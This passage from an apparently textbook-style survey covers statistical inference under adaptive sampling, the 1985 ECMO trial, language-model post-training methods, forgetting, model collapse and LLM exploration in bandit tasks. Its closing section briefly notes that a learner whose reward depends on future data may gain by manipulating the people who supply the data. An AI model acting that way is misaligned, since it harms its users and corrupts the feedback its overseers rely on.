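*Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) covers models with more structure, such as a logistic regression of purchases on visitors' characteristics. It weights each observation by the square root of a fixed reference propensity divided by the actual propensity. With a reference of 0.5, an action taken with propensity 0.9 gets a weight of 0.75, and one taken with propensity 0.1 gets 2.24. The squared weight times the propensity is 0.5 in both cases, which keeps the variance steady, as $\sqrt{e_t}$ does for simple averages. The method assumes that the regression model is correct and that the environment doesn't change.

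Another approach is to change the algorithm so that ordinary confidence intervals work. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) widens the distributions the learner draws from, so the learner explores more. In 10,000 simulated experiments with four options, two of them tied for best, intervals at every level from 75% to 99% had close to their stated coverage. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) addresses the harder case of more than two tied options.

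UCB1, which adds a bonus for rarely tried options, is stable. When one of two equally good options has been tried less, its bonus is larger, so each ends up with about half the trials. Some newer rules designed to lower worst-case regret lack this stability. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) tested several of them on two identical options over 10,000 rounds, and in every case ordinary confidence intervals contained the true value substantially less often than stated.

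Even under UCB1, the bias fades very slowly. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, study the Z-statistic, which is the estimate's error measured in standard errors and should average zero. If $m$ options tie for best and their rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, its expected value for each of them is approximately

$$-\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln T}}$$

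For two tied options with a variance of 1 (strictly, the theorem requires slightly below 1), this gives a bias of about −0.12 after 10,000 rounds and −0.10 after a million, so a hundred times as much data removes less than a fifth of it.

The bias mainly affects one-sided tests. With three tied options, normal rewards and 1,000 rounds, a test of whether an option is worse than some standard gives a false positive about 6.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A clinical trial that used such a test to drop treatments would drop adequate ones too often. In two-sided tests, fewer errors on one side roughly offset the extra errors on the other. The bias is negligible for a single best option, and for clearly inferior options it matters much less than the small sample size. Wang and colleagues conjecture that options behave as if tied when the gap between them is well below $\sqrt{2\ln T /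 T}$, which is 0.043 at 10,000 rounds. They also show that among UCB-type rules, halving the standardised bias roughly quadruples regret.

Propensity weighting can't help with UCB1 data, because the rule is deterministic. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, offer a method for such data that needs only the sampling rule itself:

1. Pick a candidate value for the option's true mean.
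2. Simulate the whole experiment many times with the same sampling rule, using the candidate value for this option and estimates for the others.
3. Keep the candidate if the observed average falls within the middle 95% of the simulated averages.

The confidence interval contains every candidate value the test does not reject. Ordinary estimates of the other options don't guarantee the right error rate, so the method sets those estimates somewhat too high. In tests on synthetic data and a political survey experiment, it achieved the intended coverage with intervals up to 50% narrower than those of existing methods.

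*Confidence sequences* are the most cautious choice. With 95% probability, they contain the true value at every moment of the experiment, whatever the sampling rule, so a team can check them daily and stop at any time. They need a known limit on the size or variability of the rewards, and they are wider than ordinary intervals. For normal noise with a known standard deviation, a standard version tuned for 1,000 observations is about 1.5 times as wide at that point.

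### Twelve newborns

In 1985 Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in newborns with severe respiratory failure. To limit the number of infants on the worse treatment, they used a rule called *randomised play-the-winner*. An imaginary urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, and a random draw decides each infant's treatment. Each time an infant survives, a ball is added for the treatment that infant received, and each time an infant dies, a ball is added for the other treatment.

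The first infant got ECMO and survived, so there were now two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second had a one in three chance of conventional treatment, received it and died. That raised the chance of ECMO to 3/4, and each later survival raised it further. The next ten infants all got ECMO and survived, so the trial ended with 11 infants on ECMO, all of whom survived, and one on conventional treatment, who died.

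Statisticians disagreed about how strong this evidence was, partly because the answer depends on what one holds fixed. Suppose the treatment made no difference, so that the second infant would have died and the others survived either way. The rule would produce the actual sequence of treatments with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \left(\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{4}{5} \times \cdots \times \frac{12}{13}\right) = \frac{1}{26} \approx 3.8\%$$

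There is also a 1.3% chance that all 12 infants would get ECMO, which would again put every survivor on ECMO. Adding the two gives a p-value of 5.1%. An analyst might instead consider only sequences in which exactly one infant gets conventional treatment, as happened. That infant is the one who died in 62% of those cases, weighted by their probability, because a death on conventional treatment makes the rule avoid that treatment afterwards. By this calculation, the trial provides almost no evidence. An ordinary exact test, which ignores the rule, gives 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

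A second American trial, published in 1989, stopped assigning infants to conventional treatment after 4 of 10 had died, compared with none of 9 on ECMO. In a larger British trial, published in 1996, which randomised evenly, 30 of 93 infants assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional treatment. The 1985 trial had assigned most infants to the better treatment, but its comparison group of one infant was too small to show which treatment was better.

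### What adaptive trials measure and what they give up

Methods for such trials have improved since 1985, but researchers still test some of their properties much more often than others. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, reviewed 36 health studies published between 2010 and 2025 and counted how many measured each property numerically:

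| Property | Studies where it was relevant | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Power (the chance of detecting a real difference) | 32 | 26 |
| False positive rate | 32 | 23 |
| Bias of the estimate | 35 | 8 |
| Interval coverage | 12 | 5 |

Most of the studies developed methods and tested them in theory or simulation. Only five described an actual trial or working system. The literature is therefore more useful for predicting whether an adaptive trial will detect a difference than whether it will measure the difference correctly.

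Giving more participants the better treatment can greatly reduce a trial's power to detect which treatment is better. In a simulation that Song and colleagues cite, with 116 participants and two treatments, allocation by the Gittins index gave the better treatment to 87.9% of them, about 44 more people than an even split would have, but power fell from 90% to 23.7%. If thousands of later patients depend on the result, such a trial could easily do more harm than good. In another simulation, with 600 participants, an adaptive design gave the better treatment to 58.4% and had a power of 85.0%, compared with 74.2% for an even split. However, the two designs also used different statistical analyses, so it isn't clear how much of the gain in power came from the allocation.

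### When adaptive sampling makes estimates better

Sampling each option in proportion to its standard deviation suits a comparison of two options and is also ideal for estimating every option's mean, but a learner usually has to estimate the standard deviations first. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) works out when it is worthwhile to run a short pilot that tries every option equally often, then sample in proportion to the estimated standard deviations.

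The gain from adaptive sampling depends on how much the options' standard deviations differ. With four options whose standard deviations are 1, 1, 1 and 5, knowing these values in advance would reduce the total squared error by 43% compared with equal sampling, and adaptive sampling beats equal sampling after a pilot of 12 trials. With standard deviations of 3, 3, 3 and 4, the largest possible reduction is 1.7%, and adaptive sampling beats equal sampling only after a pilot of 260 trials.

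If the pilot is too short, adaptive sampling can be less accurate than equal sampling. With 500 trials and four options whose standard deviations are 1, 1, 1 and 5, equal sampling has a total squared error of 0.223. Adaptive sampling after a pilot of 8 trials has an error of 0.476, because two results per option can make a noisy option look steady, and the rule then gives it very few trials. After a pilot of 28 trials, the error is 0.151, fairly close to the ideal of 0.128.

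When options either pay off or don't, splitting trials unevenly between them often gains nothing. Payoff rates of 50% and 60% have standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.49, so an even split is nearly ideal. With rates of 50% and 2%, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.14, and the ideal split would reduce the error by about 24% compared with an even one.

An experimenter who also cares about regret needs a compromise. Lin and colleagues add up the options' typical errors and the average regret per round, with a weight on each. For this combined objective, the best number of trials for an inferior option grows as $T^{2/3}$, whereas the lowest-regret rules try it only on the order of $\ln T$ times. For options that pay off 60% and 50% of the time, equal weights lead to these numbers for the worse option:

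| | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trials under a lowest-regret rule | 450 | 680 |
| Trials under the compromise | 840 | 18,400 |
| Standard error under a lowest-regret rule | 2.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Standard error under the compromise | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |

The compromise costs about 40 extra payoffs over 10,000 rounds and about 1,800 over a million.

A simple way to approximate the best mix is to explore at random with probability $t^{-1/3}$ in round $t$, which is 10% at round 1,000 and 1% at round a million, and to follow Thompson sampling otherwise. This achieves the best possible long-run rate, but that does not ensure a low loss in a short experiment. In a simulation with eight options and 1,000 rounds, its combined loss was 1.78, compared with 1.77 for sampling every option equally. A rule that recalculated the best mix after each round had a loss of 1.45,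 and the best mix chosen with full knowledge had a loss of 1.38.

### Choosing a method by goal

| Goal | How to collect the data | How to analyse them |
|---|---|---|
| The most reward during the run | Thompson sampling or UCB1 | Plain averages, with simulated intervals or confidence sequences |
| Accurate estimates of every option | Equal numbers, or a pilot and then unequal numbers if the standard deviations clearly differ | Ordinary methods after equal sampling, propensity weighting after a pilot |
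| Good reward and a valid interval on a planned end date | Thompson sampling with a minimum propensity | Doubly robust scores with adaptive weights |
| Freedom to stop at any time | Any rule, if the rewards have a known limit | Confidence sequences |
| A comparison while general conditions drift | Batches with constant propensities inside each one | A separate comparison in each batch, then a combined one |
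| Effects that differ between people | A bandit that uses their characteristics, with a minimum propensity | Regression with square-root weights |
| The value of a policy nobody has run | A log in which every action it would take had a reasonable propensity | Doubly robust evaluation, on different data from those used to choose the policy |

Whichever row applies, the team can simulate its sampling rule and analysis together before launch, first with all the options tied and then with the smallest difference it would act on. A few thousand simulated runs will show how often the interval contains the true value and how far off the estimates are. If the interval misses the true value too often when the options are tied, the team can still raise the minimum propensity or choose a different analysis, whereas after the experiment it can change only the analysis.

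## Training language models on their own outputs

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is added to the text it uses to choose the next. The model is therefore a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2026). If it trains only on answers that someone else wrote, its errors can compound, like those of the driving program that copied an expert.

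Developers can instead train a language model on its own answers. A wrong answer in training does no damage, unlike a robot's fall, and the model can restart from any point in a text. But its answers show only what it already tends to do, and a person or program has to judge them.

### Who writes the training text

| Method | Who writes the text | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model | Each token of the written answer |
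| Offline preference training | Other models, or an earlier version of this one | Which of two answers a judge preferred |
| Online preference training | The current model | A judge's preference or score for each new answer |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | The current model | Whether each answer passes |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | A stronger model's probability for each token |

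Zhao and colleagues distinguish off-policy data from offline data. A fixed file of answers that the model wrote last week is offline but nearly on-policy.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) shows the model a prompt $x$ and a written answer $y^*$, and minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the next token. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to this loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Every token therefore provides a signal, and the surprising ones pull hardest.

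Preference training starts from comparisons. In the standard form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to score answers so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. The language model then writes new answers and trains to raise their scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and the new answers. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

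$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\lambda$ a constant. Only the gap between the two answers matters. Doubling the good answer's probability and halving the bad one's gives the same loss as halving the good one's and dividing the bad one's by eight. In the second case, the model has become less likely to write either answer, and the loss doesn't reveal what it writes instead.

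Where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, the most common method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Each answer gets an *advantage*, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
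4. Training makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely and those of the others less likely.

If one answer in 16 is right, it gets an advantage of 3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes that the method therefore gives no direct credit to the step that determined whether the answer was right.

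*On-policy distillation* provides that detail. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the learner writes an answer, and a teacher model computes the probability it would give each token after the same preceding text. The loss for a token is the log of the learner's probability minus the log of the teacher's. If the learner gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the loss is 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. This is close to DAgger's corrections, with a model as the expert. The teacher can be the same model with a worked answer in its prompt, which is called *self-distillation*.

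### Comparisons that change only the data

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models of 770 million parameters with the same loss function on two sources of answers. The offline models learned from a fixed set of compared answer pairs, and the online models learned from their own fresh answers, which a reward model compared. The reward model had learned from the same fixed pairs, so the online models had no extra information about what people wanted. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human judges.

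At the same distance from the starting model, the online models won more comparisons on all four tasks. To find out why, the researchers saved everything an online model had written during training and gave it to an offline model in random order, much as in the tandem experiments. This barely helped, except on chat data from a public arena, where the offline model came much closer to the online model's performance. Training on answers from a fully trained online model didn't help much either. Shuffling the data slightly did no harm, so the text doesn't have to come from exactly the current model, only from a similar one.

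Later work found that the best source depends on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either its own answers or those of other models, with a reward model choosing the better of each pair of its own. Training on its own answers led to a win rate 5.7 percentage points higher in mathematics and 7.0 higher in coding, but 2.9 lower in creative writing and 3.3 lower in personal recommendations. They suggest that other models' answers help where people disagree about what is good. An equal mixture did better overall than either source, with the same number of pairs:

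| Source of the pairs | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.4% | 8.5% |
| Other models | 27.9% | 14.2% |
| The model itself | 27.3% | 15.2% |
| Half from each | 29.4% | 20.6% |

These are win rates against GPT-4-turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests. The model's "own" answers all came from its starting version, so the experiment tests on-policy data in a looser sense than Tang and colleagues' experiment does.

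Offline training can also be good enough when fresh data are expensive. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that training an agent to research questions on the live web cost about \$350 in search fees for 50 steps of GRPO, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead trained Qwen3-8B on 33,000 recorded searches by other models, then used DPO on 21,000 preference pairs. The resulting model scored 26.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of hard research questions in Chinese. This was slightly above the 25.5% of WebSailor-32B, which is four times as large and had online training.

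However, WebExplorer-8B, which is the same size and also trained online, scored 31.8%. The value of online training seems to vary widely between systems. In the scores that Zhou and colleagues collected, it raised WebSailor-v2-30B from 28.3% to 44.1% but left DeepDive-9B at about 15%. OffSeeker also isn't purely off-policy, because its preference pairs consisted of answers it gave after fine-tuning. Somebody had to pay for the recorded searches, although anyone can now reuse them.

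### What the model forgets

Training on a new task can damage old abilities, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on one task at a time and measured the average change on others. The fine-tuned models copied correct answers by the larger Llama-3.3-70B, while the GRPO models learned from their own. Changes are in percentage points:

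| Model and new task | SFT: new task | SFT: other tasks | GRPO: new task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

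Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases, and training with a simpler algorithm that didn't compare answers within a group caused about as little forgetting. Fine-tuning on the starting model's correct answers still caused a lot of forgetting, but there was little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This takes much less compute than generating new answers for every update.

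Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Qwen 2.5 3B in *RL's Razor*. They compared four methods on science questions, combining on-policy or off-policy data with a loss that did or didn't lower the probability of wrong answers. The model forgot little with either on-policy method and more with either off-policy method, so the on-policy data protected its old abilities, rather than the lowered probability of wrong answers.

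Their explanation is that a model forgets more the further it moves from where it started. They measured this distance on the new task by the *KL divergence*, the average log of the ratio between two models' probabilities. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by method A 60% of the time, by method B 20% of the time, and otherwise uses a method that fails. The nearest model that always succeeds keeps A and B in the same proportion, at 75% and 25%, and its distance from the original is $\ln(1/0.8) = 0.22$. Fine-tuning on a textbook that always uses B would move the model a distance of $\ln(1/0.2) = 1.61$ without making it more accurate than the nearest model.

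In a small image task, this kind of distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models it explained 71%. Models fine-tuned on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the content of the data matters more than the algorithm. But distance can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues found that its relationship with forgetting didn't always hold, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a model that moved further from the original under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning but kept more of its old abilities.

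*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts something different from the training text. These tokens are common in fine-tuning data and rare in a model's own answers. Leaving them out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach showed in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the reported forgetting came from the training settings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, with a lower learning rate (smaller changes per update) and smaller batches, which allow more updates. The model gained 1.0 point less on the new task than with aggressive settings but kept 9.3 points more on the old ones. They also repeated Chen and colleagues' worst case, Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, and found settings that matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting.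 Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, in other runs, but the model learned too little. The smaller batches may explain the difference.

On-policy data still made a difference in harder cases. With settings chosen both to learn the new task and to preserve other abilities, fine-tuning on bar exam questions raised scores on those questions by 23.3 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of settings. On science questions and tool use, the two methods performed about equally well.

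Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. Fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3-32B hurt Gemma much more broadly than it hurt Qwen, probably because the answers were less like Gemma's own.

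A developer should therefore measure the model's existing abilities while choosing settings, whichever method they use. A few benchmarks can be enough. Joshi and colleagues found that three, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as their full set of nine.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO compares answers within a group, so a group in which every answer is wrong teaches the model nothing. All the rewards equal the average, and every advantage is zero. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $n$ answers has no success with probability $(1-p)^n$:

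| Chance of solving the problem | No success in 16 attempts | No success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |

A group in which every answer is correct is equally useless, and if the model solves a problem 99% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 answers will be all correct.

Larger groups help less than the table suggests, because they use more attempts per problem. With 6,400 attempts at problems the model solves 1% of the time, a developer can try 400 problems 16 times each and expect 59 groups with a success, or 100 problems 64 times each and expect 47. Larger groups are worthwhile mainly when there are few suitable problems. At a success rate of one in a million, no practical group size is large enough to make a success likely.

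*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems with no successful attempts are the ones that most need new reasoning. A curriculum can help the model solve them by starting with easier versions. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 1% of the time. If it is given the first 10 steps of a known solution, it succeeds 11% of the time, and only 16% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. Once the model is good at the second half, the developer can give it fewer steps. The same backward order worked in the Atari games described earlier, and both methods need a known successful route to start from.

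A model can also learn from signals that don't depend on its own success. A teacher's token probabilities are informative even when all the model's answers are wrong, and a written solution can show the model an approach it might never have produced. According to *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), training on such off-policy text is efficient when the text stays close to situations the model can reach itself, but brittle when the text is narrow or the training is too aggressive. It is therefore common to fine-tune the model until it succeeds occasionally, then switch to reinforcement learning.

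### How training reduces variety

Successful training on a model's own outputs also makes its answers more alike. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared how Qwen3-4B began its answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of different openings among 16 answers to a problem fell from 15.6 to 3.2, and after training the answers nearly always began with a version of "Alright, I have this problem". Solution methods also became less varied. Cheng and colleagues sorted Qwen3-14B's answers to 240 questions by method and found that the average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

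Researchers usually track this with *entropy*, $-\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and zero when it always picks the same one. In the example above, where method A has a probability of 60%, B has 20% and a failing method has 20%, it is 0.95. Both working methods earn a reward of 1, but the model tries A three times as often, so A gets three times as much reinforcement. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the push on each method's score is its probability times its reward's lead over the average:

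$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.12 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad 0.2 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.04 \quad \text{for B}$$

A's lead over B therefore grows, although B is just as good. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that without a penalty for leaving the starting model, training ends with only the working method that was most likely at first. Entropy is then zero, and a later problem that only B can solve has become impossible. (Shenfeld and colleagues' theory predicts that A and B would keep their proportions, but it assumes an idealised kind of update.)

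A KL penalty is the standard remedy. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each option's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the option's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, this gives 73% for A, 24% for B and 3% for the failing method. A and B keep their three-to-one ratio, but some failures remain.

An *entropy bonus* is a kind of exploration bonus that rewards the model for variety itself. With a bonus of weight $\alpha$ and no KL penalty, each option's probability ends up proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, regardless of its starting value. With $\alpha = 0.3$, A and B get 49% each and the failing method gets 2%. But in language, there are usually far more wrong answers than right ones. If there were 1,000 failing methods instead of one, the same bonus would leave A and B with only 5% combined. Reducing $\alpha$ to about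 0.1 would bring them back to 98%. A safer design gives the bonus only to correct answers that use an unusual method.

Many algorithms also limit the size of each update. They stop raising a token's probability once it has grown by a fixed proportion, often 20%. A token at 1% can reach only 1.2% before the next round of answers, while one at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit so that the probabilities of rare tokens can grow faster.

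Longer training had opposite effects in two studies. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that as training went on, the model solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 256 attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps and found that it could solve a wider range of problems. They used many types of task and a KL penalty, and periodically replaced the reference model with the current one so that the penalty wouldn't halt progress. Training time alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

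### New abilities or better use of old ones

These results are part of a dispute over whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new abilities or mostly makes it more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, an effect researchers call *sharpening*. The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) is 5%, but it almost certainly solves both problems within 128 attempts. A trained model that solves the first problem 80% of the time and never solves the second has a pass@1 of 40%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) can't exceed 50%.

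Yue and colleagues found this crossing in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on mathematics, coding and visual puzzles. On one mathematics benchmark, the starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the researchers read the starting model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest solvable questions in a set of school problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Models that had learned from a stronger teacher did solve problems beyond the starting model's range.

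Two papers from October 2026 complicate this finding. Cheng and colleagues often saw the same crossing in mathematics, but training Qwen3-14B on mathematics raised its pass@1 on a task called BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question.

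Neither figure proves that the model learned something new. If the starting model uses a method 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that the method won't appear in any of 16 answers. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 64%, even if the model learns no new method. Cheng and colleagues' own theory explains both the gains and the losses as changes in how often the model uses the methods it already has.

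Zhang and colleagues tested sharpening directly. They took Qwen3-4B-Base, which solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems at the first attempt, and a trained version that solved 19.3%, and changed how the starting model wrote:

| How the starting model wrote its answers | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Normally | 10.0% |
| With "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| With the trained model's token wherever their top choices differed | 18.4% |

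The two models' top choices differed at only about 4% of tokens. A fourth method, which made the starting model favour whole answers to which it already gave high probability, brought no consistent gain on AIME, though it helped on easier problems. This is evidence against the simplest version of sharpening, since favouring those answers didn't reproduce the gains from training. But the result also fits the view that the starting model already had most of the skills, and that training changed a few decisions about when to use them. Combining the two models kept more variety than the trained model and solved more problems within 256 attempts (67.5% against 61.4%), but required running both models for every token.

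For someone building a system, the distinction often matters less than the success rate. A model that used to solve a problem once in a million attempts and now solves it half the time has gained a usable ability, even if it could always have solved the problem in principle. The distinction matters more when choosing what to do next. If the starting model never succeeds, more training on its own attempts will probably achieve little without a teacher, a curriculum or a bonus for exploring. These experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't set a limit on what larger models and longer training can do.

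### When models learn from recycled text

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, but a checker determines which parts of that text to encourage. Without such a check, each generation of models inherits the previous one's errors and produces less varied text, which is called *model collapse*.

Suppose 1% of human documents are in some rare style, and each new model learns from 100 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 documents is in the rare style, in which case models that only reproduce their training data can never write in that style again. Other rare features disappear the same way, one after another, so the chance that two documents differ in a given respect falls on average by 1% per generation and halves after 69 generations.

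In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each new version on text generated by the previous one. The text got steadily worse. When they kept 10% of the original articles in each round, it got only slightly worse.

Keeping all the earlier data works better still. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues analysed a simple regression that learns from its own predictions. If each generation's data replace the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the new data are added to the old, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the total and adds at most about $1/i^2$ of the original error. The total then never exceeds

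$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the first generation's error. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. The cost is that the data keep growing, and with them the cost of training.

Filtering a model's outputs before training on them reduces errors but doesn't prevent a loss of variety. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 93% of the accepted answers are right, so the next model can learn from better text than the last one produced. But with equal numbers of attempts, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields 90 times as many correct accepted answers as one it solves 1% of the time. A developer who recycles text should therefore limit the number of answers kept per problem, and keep human text for the styles and subjects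 that the checker can't judge.

### How well models explore when they have to act

A language model can also be the learner in a bandit problem, with earlier choices and rewards listed in its prompt. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 this way in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024). In one problem, the model chose among five buttons 100 times. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. Most versions of the prompt failed, usually because the model stopped trying the best button early on and never returned to it. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the prompt hinted that it should explore, summarised each button's results and asked it to reason step by step.

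A language model can work out the right choice and still not make it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to work through an upper-confidence-bound rule before each choice. Its reasoning was right 87% of the time, but even then it picked the option with the best results so far in 58% of cases and the option the rule called for in 21%. Reinforcement learning on its own reasoning made Gemma 2 explore more and lowered its regret.

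Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models explore. Tests on realistic tasks are more recent but harder to interpret. In the scores that Zhou and colleagues collected, OpenAI's o3 got 58% on BrowseComp-ZH, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 48% and OffSeeker got 27%. Such tasks require many searches, including some that find nothing useful, but a model can also score well because of greater knowledge or better reading comprehension.

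A developer can run the button test on any model in an afternoon. The average reward is a weak measure, because a model that tries every button once and then sticks with one that gave a reward would average about 0.46 per press, barely more than the 0.44 from pressing at random. A better measure is how many runs, out of a few hundred, have no presses of the best button in the second half. If that happens often, the simplest fix is to let Thompson sampling choose the button and use the language model only for what it does better, such as turning written feedback into a reward.

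## Limiting the harm that exploration can do

The button test is harmless because a wrong press loses one reward and leaves all five buttons in place. Outside a test, a learner may try an action to get information and do damage that no later action can repair. A separate danger is that a learner whose reward depends on its future data may gain by changing the people or inputs that supply the data. Safeguards against accidents do little to prevent this, since a system can manipulate its users without having an accident.

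### When a mistake can't be undone

Rules with low regret try every option often enough to notice a good one, which is reasonable if a bad try affects only one round. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show why this fails when the harm is permanent. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. A learner that picks at random ends up in Hell half the time, and it can't go back even though it then knows which action was right.

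Most guarantees of low regret either rule out mistakes the learner can't undo or ignore their lasting harm. Some assume that someone periodically resets the learner, or that it can get from any situation to any other. Others compare the learner with the best policy starting from its current situation. By that standard, a learner that has driven a car off a cliff incurs no further regret, since no policy could do better from the bottom.

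Averages can also hide the problem, because the average over many runs can differ from what one run earns over time. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives multiplicative rewards as a typical case. Suppose a policy multiplies a fund by 1.5 or by 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over many funds grows by 5% a round, reaching 131 times the starting amount after 100 rounds. But a fund with equal numbers of good and bad rounds shrinks by 10% every two rounds, losing more than 99% of its value after 100. An algorithm that maximises expected reward would still choose this policy.

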